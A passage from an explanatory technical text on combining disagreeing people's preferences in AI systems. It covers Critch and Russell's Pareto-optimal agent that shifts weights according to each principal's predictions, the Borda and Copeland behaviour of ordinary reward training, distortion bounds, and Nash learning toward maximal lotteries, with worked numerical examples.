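| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| Split if red, all to Bob if green | 18 | 29 |

The third policy is a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from it, so both prefer it to an even split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake is worth 30r, splitting it is worth 20 and giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r). These values don't depend on the cake's colour, so the robot gives Bob the cake if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is higher.

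When r is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it to Bob are equally good. Even if the robot let the colour decide between them, Alice would never get more than half, so she would expect at most 20. The same applies to Bob when r is 2/3. Every fixed-weight policy is therefore worse than the bet for at least one of them.

The bet also appeals to Alice and Bob only if they disagree strongly. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, each would expect 18 from the bet and would rather split the cake.

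### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are initial weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the agent always chooses the action that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid a)\,E_1[U_1 \mid h] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o \mid a)\,E_2[U_2 \mid h]$$

Here h is the history so far, made up of the observations o and the actions a. P₁(o | a) is the probability that Alice's model gave to those observations, given what the agent did. E₁[U₁ | h] is the utility she would expect from the action, using her own beliefs after updating them on the history. The second term does the same for Bob. (If one weight is zero, the guarantee is weaker: no other policy is better for both.)

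If the cake is red, the agent multiplies Alice's term by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. The initial weights are equal, so we can leave out the shared factor of ½. The score is then 0.9 × 30 = 27 for giving Alice the cake, 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob, so the agent gives it to Alice.

The shift compounds over time. If Alice's model gives each observation a 90% chance and Bob's gives it 60%, her weight relative to his grows by 50% with each observation. After ten observations, it is 58 times his. If Bob's model can be updated on what the agent sees, his later predictions become as good as hers and his relative weight stops falling.

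In Raiffa's defence of the linear pool, weight shifts between people in the same proportions, but the weights apply only to beliefs. For an agent that uses each person's own beliefs, the weights also determine whose wishes it serves.

The theorem doesn't determine the initial weights. In an earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be very unlikely to agree to it.

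### The proof

The proof has three steps.

1. The agent can choose at random between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one. Each principal's expected utility from this mixture is the average of what the two policies would give. If we plot every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the points therefore fill a convex shape with straight edges. Any point on its upper-right boundary maximises some weighted sum w₁x + w₂y. In the cake example, the corners of that boundary are (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30), and the even split at (20, 20) lies inside it. The bet has the highest weighted sum whenever Alice's initial weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.
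2. Now imagine that a hidden coin decides how the world works. With probability w₁, the world behaves as Alice believes and only her utility counts. With probability w₂, it behaves as Bob believes and only his counts. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary world is the weighted sum from the first step. Finding a Pareto-optimal policy is therefore the same problem as finding the best policy for a single decision-maker who has one model and one utility function.
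3. A single decision-maker can do no better than to choose the best action at each point, given what has happened so far. What the agent observes is evidence about the hidden coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose Alice's world is proportional to w₁P₁(o | a), and the probability that it chose Bob's is proportional to w₂P₂(o | a). Multiplying these by the expected utilities in the two worlds gives the formula.

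If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the agent can divide both terms by the same number. This leaves the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's rule.

Nobody has to believe the coin is real. Critch calls it a fiction that links facts to values, because it makes the colour of a cake count as evidence about whose utility function is "correct". He suggests that someone torn between several moral outlooks might reason this way without noticing, and feel that they were learning the answer to a moral question from experience.

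### The filter after a trial run

Suppose the platform's owner lets an agent decide about the filter, and the agent first tries it on old posts. The trial shows that the filter would mostly remove posts from Ben's side, so it is worth +1 to Ana and −5 to Ben. Only the ratio of the initial weights matters, so we can set both to 1.

| Rule | Value of running the filter | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−5) = −4 | Don't run it |
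| Weights shifted by the trial | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 | Run it |

The agent with shifted weights would also have run the filter if the trial had gone the other way. Before the trial, Ana and Ben each expect to gain 0.4 from this agent and 0 from one with fixed weights, which never runs the filter. After the trial, Ben knows he will lose 5. The agent counts his loss at a tenth of its size because he had given it only a one-in-ten chance.

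### Fairness against cooperation

This is the spurious unanimity that restricted Pareto was designed to exclude, and it also occurs in the cake example. If the true chance of red is q, Alice can expect 30q from the bet and Bob 30(1 − q), for a total of 30. An even split gives a total of 40, so no value of q makes the bet better for both.

Critch doesn't defend the bet as fair. In a podcast interview, he told Filan (2020) that the result is "not normative" and that he expects bad outcomes if people simply apply the formula. He is interested in Pareto-optimal policies because they make people more likely to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 25 by buying their own robot. They would refuse to share one that always splits the cake, but both would agree to share one that bets. Critch and Russell have in mind two nations that might otherwise race to build separate military AI systems,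 which would leave less time to make either one safe.

This reply is stronger when people can walk away, as nations can, because a deal that looks fair to an outsider is no use if one of them refuses it. Raters usually can't walk away, and the platform's owner can reject the filter without losing either user, so there is little to gain from honouring the bet in those cases.

Even people who could walk away may not want the bet. In the published reviews of a later version of the work, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, a reviewer objected that people often prefer a fair agreement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

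Economists face the same choice in financial markets, where traders with different beliefs bet against one another. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to rank markets whose traders disagree, and use it to argue that restrictions on trade can be worthwhile. The restrictions they study include borrowing limits and transaction costs.

A comparable restriction on an agent would be a minimum weight for each principal. With a minimum of 20%, the robot would still give Alice the whole red cake, because her weight of 80% is above 2/3. With a minimum of 40%, it would always split the cake. This would protect Bob from his own mistake, but beforehand he and Alice would each expect 20 instead of 27. If they could each get 25 elsewhere, they would no longer cooperate.

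### Poor forecasters lose their influence

Over time, the formula can leave a principal with almost no influence. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found the same pattern in a model economy. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives or ends up with a vanishing share of the goods depends only on the consumer's beliefs and patience, not on how much the consumer gets out of those goods. Among consumers who learn by Bayes' rule and haven't ruled out the truth, those who started with fewer unknowns to learn about do better, so being open-minded can be a disadvantage. These conclusions may not hold in incomplete markets, where traders can't bet on everything.

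In a market, this process may at least have a public benefit. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes the economist Paul Cootner's 1964 argument that traders who forecast well would grow richer, influence prices more and so bring them closer to true values. The argument doesn't apply to an agent's values, because serving Alice's wishes more and Bob's less doesn't make the agent better informed. Bob's mistake about the colour of a cake also doesn't justify giving him less of it.

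Filan suggested that people broadly accept markets that reward knowledge, and that someone with little information can buy a small share of every company. Critch replied that many people don't accept the result, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests. Bob could do something similar to buying a share of every company by asking the agent to judge his interests by Alice's probabilities. The two models would then always make the same predictions and his weight would stay fixed, but he would depend on her being right about what is good for him.

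### An agent on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake with two goals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the agent slips into a neighbouring square on 20% of its moves.

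In the first test, every move did succeed. The agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Under Principal 2's model, eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%, so by then Principal 1's weight had grown about sixfold relative to Principal 2's.

In the second test, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A weight of zero can never recover, because the formula updates weights only by multiplying them. Anyone who states a belief with complete certainty can therefore lose all influence after one observation that contradicts it.

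A principal who is losing may want to end the agreement, so Desai and colleagues also calculated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each position, running 100 simulations from each with that principal's own model. In the first test, Principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. In the second, Principal 1's expectations collapsed after the first slip.

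At these moments, a real principal would try to renegotiate or switch the agent off. Critch and Russell accept that their approach works only if people will uphold the agreement after the agent has settled the bets in it. A binding contract might hold two companies to such an agreement, but nations have no court that could reliably enforce one. If Alice expects Bob to back out whenever the cake is red, the bet is worth much less than 27 to her, and she may prefer the even split.

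The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test how people would behave. Conference reviewers pointed out that the grid was tiny and that the agent could see its whole state, although the theory is about agents with incomplete information. One also objected to the term "reinforcement learning", which normally means learning from rewards, because the agent plans from models it has from the start.

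### Reasons to stay silent or to lie

The rule can discourage people from correcting one another. Suppose Alice secretly sees that the cake is red. If she says nothing, the bet gives her the whole cake, worth 30. If she tells Bob and he believes her, they have nothing left to bet on, and with equal weights she gets 20. Even if neither has looked, each expects 27 while they disagree and 20 once they agree, so both have a reason to avoid a conversation that might lead them to agree.

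Bob also has little reason to improve his beliefs after the agent starts. The agent keeps using the model he gave it, even if he later realises, by thinking harder, that the model was poor. Critch told Filan that this is a major shortcoming, since people often change their minds without seeing anything new.

People may also misreport their beliefs, and the rule can reward them for it. In the cake example, suppose Alice claims to be 50% sure of red when she is 90% sure. If the cake is red, her weight is still five times Bob's, so she gets all of it. If it is green, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, which is close enough for the robot to split the cake. By her true beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. One of the conference reviewers thought the rule would prevent misreporting, because a principal gains by supplying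 a model that predicts well, but Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his work leaves open.

### Settling what can be settled first

Critch and Russell say it is critical that the principals know one another's beliefs. If Bob learned only after the agreement that Alice was 90% sure of red, he might wonder what she knew and no longer want the bet.

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem makes it puzzling that such a disagreement could last. It shows that two people who reason by Bayes' rule from the same starting probabilities can't have common knowledge that they disagree. Critch thinks real people start from different probabilities because their genes, culture and education differ. But he also doubts that they often have common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people arguing about privacy might narrow their dispute to whether losing privacy would cause distress,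 without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". This doubt also counts against Critch's own theorem, which describes a lasting disagreement that both sides fully understand.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that an AI system first help people resolve their factual disputes. If discussion failed, the system would look for a plan that both sides could accept, using Critch and Russell's conditions. They cite a procedure by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that brings the estimates of two people with the same prior beliefs to within ε of each other after they exchange about 1/ε² bits of information. Agreement to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 bits, which is less than a short text message contains.

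Critch and Krueger propose encouraging people to speak openly by letting them tell the AI system things in private and by designing the rules so that nobody regrets having been honest. They compare such rules to those of auctions in which bidders never regret bidding what an item is worth to them. They also warn that a system that pushes too hard for agreement could produce groupthink, and that the same techniques could be used to manipulate people.

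Few researchers have followed up the theorem. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individuals in several groups had taken an interest, but no whole laboratory had. The practical obstacle is that each principal has to supply a probability for everything the agent might observe after anything it might do, whereas Ana and Ben had to give only one number each.

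## How ordinary reward training combines disagreeing raters

Ordinary reward training uses only raters' choices between pairs of answers, which is much less information than Critch and Russell's agent needs from people. It also combines their preferences by a definite rule, which in the simplest case is the Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. The developer draws pairs from the list at random, with D(y) as the chance of drawing response y, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. With unlimited data, training looks for the scores r that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss

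$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A comparison adds a lot to the loss if the scores made its result look unlikely.

At the minimum, no small change in a single score reduces the loss any further. Differentiating with respect to r(y) and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

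The left-hand side is the share of y's comparisons that the model predicts it will win, and the right-hand side is the share it actually wins, which is its Borda score. (A response drawn against itself counts as half a win on both sides.) Training therefore matches each response's average win rate exactly, though the model may still mispredict particular comparisons.

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win rates back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the link with Borda for RLHF in 2024.

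### A hundred raters and three answers

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers about the bypass. Answer A argues for the bypass, B sets out both sides, and C argues against it. From best to worst, sixty raters rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share the trained model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
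| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The model's predicted win rates have the same averages. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first, although 60% of the raters prefer A to both B and C.

Policy training then widens the gap. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and β = 5, the trained model answers B 82% of the time and A 18%.

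Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Nobody ranked C first, but including it changes the winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar case with five people and three colours, where red gets the highest Borda score although three of the five like blue best.

Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how strongly the raters prefer some answers to others. Suppose each rater's best, middle and worst answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals are then 60 for A, 70 for B and 20 for C. These are the Borda scores multiplied by 100, so the Borda count agrees with relative utilitarianism when utilities are evenly spaced. If the sixty raters instead value B at only 0.1, their rankings don't change, but B's total falls to 46 and A should win.

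Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. It picks the compromise that few people object to. That is reasonable when writing about a bypass, but it also tends to reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Taking the majority's label first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this before training, on the view that minority labels are noise. Discarding those labels changes the aggregation rule.

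In the example, A beats B and A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. After the majority vote, all three results enter the data as certain wins. The derivation above still holds, with every P(y ≻ z) replaced by 1 or 0, so the model now ranks responses by the share of head-to-head contests they win. This is the *Copeland rule*. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. (Because A never loses, its score would rise without limit, but a small penalty on large scores stops this and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

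Under the Copeland rule, a response that a majority prefers to every alternative, called a *Condorcet winner*, always wins. However, a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous one. The rule also can't pick a winner for the 23 raters whose majorities form a cycle, because each of the three answers beats one other and they all tie. Training on these raters' original comparisons would put C first.

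### When each comparison has one rater

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that the conflict with majorities seldom arises in practice. Developers usually pay for one label per comparison, so every result in the data is already a 1 or a 0. Ordinary training then follows the Copeland rule without anyone taking a vote. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on such data ranks any Condorcet winner first, and reproduces the whole majority ranking if the majorities are consistent.

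The proof is sound, but when each comparison has only one label, the majority it refers to is a single rater. Suppose the developer draws a new rater at random for each of the three comparisons in the example. A, the answer most raters prefer, wins both of its comparisons and comes first only 36% of the time. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the three labels form a cycle. If a single rater ranks all three answers, as was usual for InstructGPT, the model learns that person's ranking, and A comes first 60% of the time.

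The result also requires that the model can score each response independently. A real reward model is trained on thousands of similar prompts, each labelled by a different person, and it can't memorise a separate ranking for each one. If it treats the balanced answers to all these prompts alike, the single labels add up to the same 60%, 60% and 100% as before, and B wins again. So one label per comparison protects majorities mainly when the model fits each prompt separately, whereas developers generally want a reward model to generalise across prompts.

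Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", because it comes from the cost of labels. They recommend using the majority's label wherever several raters judge the same pair. Collecting one label per comparison doesn't guarantee that the scores respect every unanimous preference. By their definition, a lone label is a unanimous preference, and when three labels form a cycle, no set of scores can respect all three.

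They also propose a stricter test for models that answer at random: each answer should appear about as often as raters rank it first. In the example, that means 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. Ordinary training on all 100 raters' comparisons, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, gives 38% for A, 51% for B and 11% for C.

### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda score depends on the list of alternatives, so adding copies of an answer can change the winner, as it can under variance scaling. For example, the list might contain several versions of A that differ only in wording, with raters split evenly between them.

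| Versions of A on the list | Borda score of each version of A | Borda score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

With four versions of A, A wins, even though no rater has changed their mind. Each new version adds a comparison that B usually loses, while the versions of A are mostly compared with one another and tie.

If the model that generates the candidate answers produces four arguments for the road for every balanced answer, that ratio affects the estimate of what the raters want. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to merge because someone has to decide when two texts count as the same answer.

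In 2025, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang set out what a method would need to avoid this, and Halpern and colleagues retell their result. Adding a response very close to an existing one should barely change the old scores, and the two close responses should get almost the same score. Ordinary training doesn't meet these requirements. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang instead weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses and adds a small penalty on large scores. Four versions of A would share the weight that one version had, and B would win again however many versions of A the list contained.

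The guarantee depends on how the developer measures closeness, and it assumes that raters' preferences change only gradually between neighbouring responses. For example, "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, but a measure that treated them as near-duplicates would largely ignore the most important difference, the dose.

For large models, half of the problem is probably mild. A reward model scores text by its features, and paraphrases have similar features, so they will usually get similar scores without special weighting. The other half remains, because many paraphrases together still take up a large share of the comparisons the model learns from.

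### Reversing a unanimous preference

If the reward model can score each response independently, ordinary training never overrules a preference that all raters share, as long as each rater's ranking is consistent. Suppose every rater prefers y to z. Any rater who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that response, so y wins at least as often as z against every other response. Since y also beats z, y has the higher Borda score.

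Actual reward models have to score responses that were not in their training data, so they compute scores from features that responses share. The simplest version is a linear reward, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Some rankings may be impossible whatever the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but it cannot produce the other four of the six possible orders.

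*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that, because of this limit, a trained linear reward can favour one response even when every rater prefers another. This happens for some sets of responses and raters under the Bradley-Terry loss and the other convex losses in common use, even when different weights would respect the raters' shared preference.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with an example that needs only one rater. In one version, the rater values each unit of thoroughness at 0.5 and each unit of politeness at 1. The reward model learns a weight for each quality, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1.

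| Response | Thoroughness | Politeness | Rater's utility | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers Z to Y, but the model ranks Y higher. Its best weights are 0.998 for thoroughness and 0.055 for politeness. X is far more thorough than the other two, so a high weight on thoroughness lets the model predict two of the comparisons with high confidence. Y and Z are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss. Weights in the rater's own proportions would rank all three correctly, but the total loss would be 1.68 instead of 1.34.

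Without a limit on the weights, the model could fit this rater perfectly by making all the gaps larger. Disagreement between raters creates such a limit. When two groups want opposite things, a large gap in the scores fits one group but adds heavily to the loss from the other, so the weights stay small. Training then uses these limited weights to fit the comparisons that are most frequent or involve the largest differences, which can outweigh a small improvement that every rater wants. For instance, if long answers usually win, a reward model could give a higher score to a slightly longer answer that contains an insult.

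Hundreds of raters rarely agree perfectly, so the result may have little practical effect in groups that large. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when developers judge responses against a few written principles, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI. If each principle counts as a voter, a reversal means that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

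### Larger reward models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Their result covers polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, given a suitable limit on the weights. The failure can occur with only three raters, two of whom agree on everything. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that unanimity can also fail with deeper networks and with transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

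These theorems show that for each size of model, some dataset causes a reversal, and that these datasets grow with the model. The dataset for polynomials of degree *d* has d(d + 1) + 2 carefully placed responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The theorems don't show how often the data developers collect would cause a reversal in a model with billions of parameters.

Changing the training data can make a linear reward preserve every preference that all raters share, including preferences about responses outside that data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this happens if at least two raters have different tastes and the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. An even spread of directions is not enough on its own.

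The second condition is easy to meet, because a developer can rescale each difference before computing the loss. In the example, rescaling would keep X's large lead in thoroughness from outweighing the choice between Y and Z. Spreading the directions evenly is harder, because it requires giving more weight to unusual comparisons or collecting new ones, and a feature space with thousands of dimensions has many directions to cover.

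Even such ideal data don't make the reward follow majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of raters have one taste and 49% another, a majority rule gives the first group everything, and a shift of two percentage points would give everything to the second.

For a fixed dataset, Nasipuri and colleagues test whether any linear reward could do better. They let each response's score differ from the weighted sum by its own adjustment, then find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. A linear reward can satisfy these preferences if the total is zero, but not if the total is above zero and the required gap between scores is small enough.

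The adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so they can't help score new ones. A second version of the method looks for weights that break few of these preferences without the adjustments. On real preferences from the Machine Deliberation dataset, its linear reward broke 16% fewer of them than one trained with the ordinary loss. So ordinary training breaks some preferences it could have kept, but most of the violations remained, and the test covered only linear rewards.

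Richer features can also expose majority cycles, which no single score can reproduce. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into the part caused by these cycles and the part caused by features too coarse to tell responses apart. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. A model that can't distinguish the first from the third has to predict an even split between them. Features that distinguish all three remove that restriction, but the model still can't fit the cycle.

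In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that adding features reduced the first kind of error but increased the second. The total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This is weaker evidence against rich features than it may seem, because a model that can ignore its extra features can always do at least as well as a coarser one. Any rise in the total must therefore come from limits on the scores or on the training. The experiments do show that more disagreement becomes visible as reward models improve.

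### How much total utility training can lose

A developer who cares about total utility may accept a model that overrules a majority if people are better off on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far ordinary training can fall short of that aim. Its measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, taken over the possible population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 4 means that some population gets only a quarter of the average utility it could have had.

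In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

The constant η describes how reliably choices follow utilities. When η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and when η is 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x more than 99% of the time. (It is separate from β, the strength of policy training.)

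Suppose η is 10 and 100 people vote on two answers about a medicine. Answer A includes a warning that ten of them need, so to those ten A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The other ninety don't need the warning, so to them A is worth 0 and B, which is shorter, is worth 0.025.

The ten almost always pick A. The ninety pick B 56% of the time, so B gets 51% of all votes. Ordinary training therefore scores B higher, and if the policy is unconstrained, the model always gives B. B's average utility is 0.0225, less than a quarter of the 0.1 that A would have given.

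The loss comes from the shape of the choice curve. Near indifference, the chance of a vote rises at a rate of η/4 per unit of utility, which is 2.5 when η is 10. A full-strength preference can raise that chance by at most half, from 50% to 100%. Weak preferences can therefore count up to about η/2 times as much per unit of utility as strong ones.

This affects every method that works from such votes. If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

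$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 5.00 for η = 10. Ordinary training can do worse. With no penalty for leaving the starting model, it puts all the probability on the Borda winner, and its distortion lies between about η and a constant multiple of η² when η is large. The lower of these limits is already twice the best possible guarantee, which another training method achieves. The bounds also apply to LM Arena's leaderboard, which fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from users with very different needs.

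These ratios depend on where the utility scale has its zero. If both medical answers were worth 1 more to everyone, no votes would change, but the averages would be 1.10 and 1.02 and the loss would look trivial. Distortion is therefore most informative when zero has a real meaning, such as the value of a useless answer.

In practice, developers penalise drift from the starting model, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Gölz and colleagues found that this can make the distortion of ordinary training much worse. It can grow exponentially with η, and it has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

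*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) argues that such losses occur only under unusual conditions. Its analysis caps the rewards and considers how far the responses that raters compared differ from the ones the starting model writes. When the two match, it finds, ordinary training can come close to the best average utility, and otherwise the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. OpenAI roughly met the matching condition with InstructGPT, whose raters ranked the model's own answers, but a developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers may not. If the penalty is weak, though, matching the two doesn't help the ten people who needed the warning, because it wouldn't change anyone's vote.

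## Training methods that apply a chosen aggregation rule

Of the 100 raters who compared three answers about the bypass, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Ordinary reward training follows the Borda count, so it ranks B, the balanced answer, first. A developer who would rather follow majorities, maximise average utility or protect the group that fares worst can train for that goal directly. Some methods for doing this need only ordinary comparisons, while others need each comparison labelled with the rater who made it.

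### When a maximal lottery mixes

A maximal lottery is a random choice among answers that no other random choice beats by majority preference on average. Let M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every lottery q,

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0$$

If one answer beats each of the others by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the lottery picks A.

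The lottery mixes answers when the majorities form a cycle, as they did among the 23 raters in the first example. A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3, and C beat A by 7. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. With these probabilities, A breaks even on average against a draw from the lottery, because it leads B by 1 vote 7/11 of the time and trails C by 7 votes 1/11 of the time. B and C also break even. C won the Borda count, but the lottery picks it only 9% of the time.

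Maximal lotteries don't give minorities a share in proportion to their size. In the 60/40 example, the 40 raters in the minority get their least favourite answer every time. A small change in opinion can also have a large effect. If one of the 23 raters who ranked A first and B second swapped the two, B would beat both other answers, and its probability would rise from 64% to 100%.

The main argument for the rule is that it nearly avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, because it satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that no other random rule does. In the 60/40 example, the maximal lottery picks A whether or not C is on the list, while the Borda winner changes from A to B when C is added.

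### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a way to train a language model towards such a lottery. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. If P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′, the aim is to find

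$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Two policies compete for people's approval in a game. At the game's *Nash equilibrium*, neither policy can win more often by changing. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. The proof allows for indifferent raters if they choose at random, so the developer should shuffle the order of the two answers.

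Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy with the starting model.
2. Estimate each answer's win rate w against the opponent's answers.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(sw), where s is the step size, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the new policy.

The 60/40 example shows why the opponent has to change during training. Against a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, B wins 63% of the time and A wins 57%, so B gains the most at first. But C loses most of its contests, so its share shrinks. Once that share falls below 20%, A wins more often than B and eventually becomes the dominant answer. Training against the fixed starting model would have settled on B. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a similar change across the field,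 from training against a fixed policy to self-play.

Developers also penalise drift from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the algorithms then target a smoothed equilibrium, in which weaker answers keep some probability. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and the penalty has a weight τ of 0.05, the equilibrium gives A 83% of the time, B 15% and C less than 3%. With τ = 0.5, the figures are 39% for A, 40% for B and 21% for C, so a strong penalty can bring back the Borda winner, B.

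A weak penalty slows training down. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the policy's distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}$$

Making τ ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps for the same guarantee.

### Evidence for Nash learning

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. Their best version trained against an opponent that was mostly the current policy, mixed with a little of the starting model. The judge preferred its summaries to those of an ordinary RLHF model 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for pure self-play and 14.8% for training only against the starting model. They warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the preference model used in their method and the reward model used in RLHF may have differed in quality.

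*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested aggregation by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours. When most of the population liked blue best but red had the highest Borda score, the model trained with RLHF answered red almost every time, while the one trained with a self-play method answered blue. Removing green from the list made the RLHF model switch to blue. When preferences formed an even cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although the data favoured no colour. These results confirm the theory for single-word answers from a complete list, a much easier setting than choosing among long texts.

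Later work has concentrated on making the method practical. Rosset and colleagues proposed Direct Nash Optimization in 2024, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent reimplementation. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, a stronger model adds one, and an AI annotator scores them all. The developer keeps only pairs with clearly different scores and trains on them with DPO. Three rounds raised the win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

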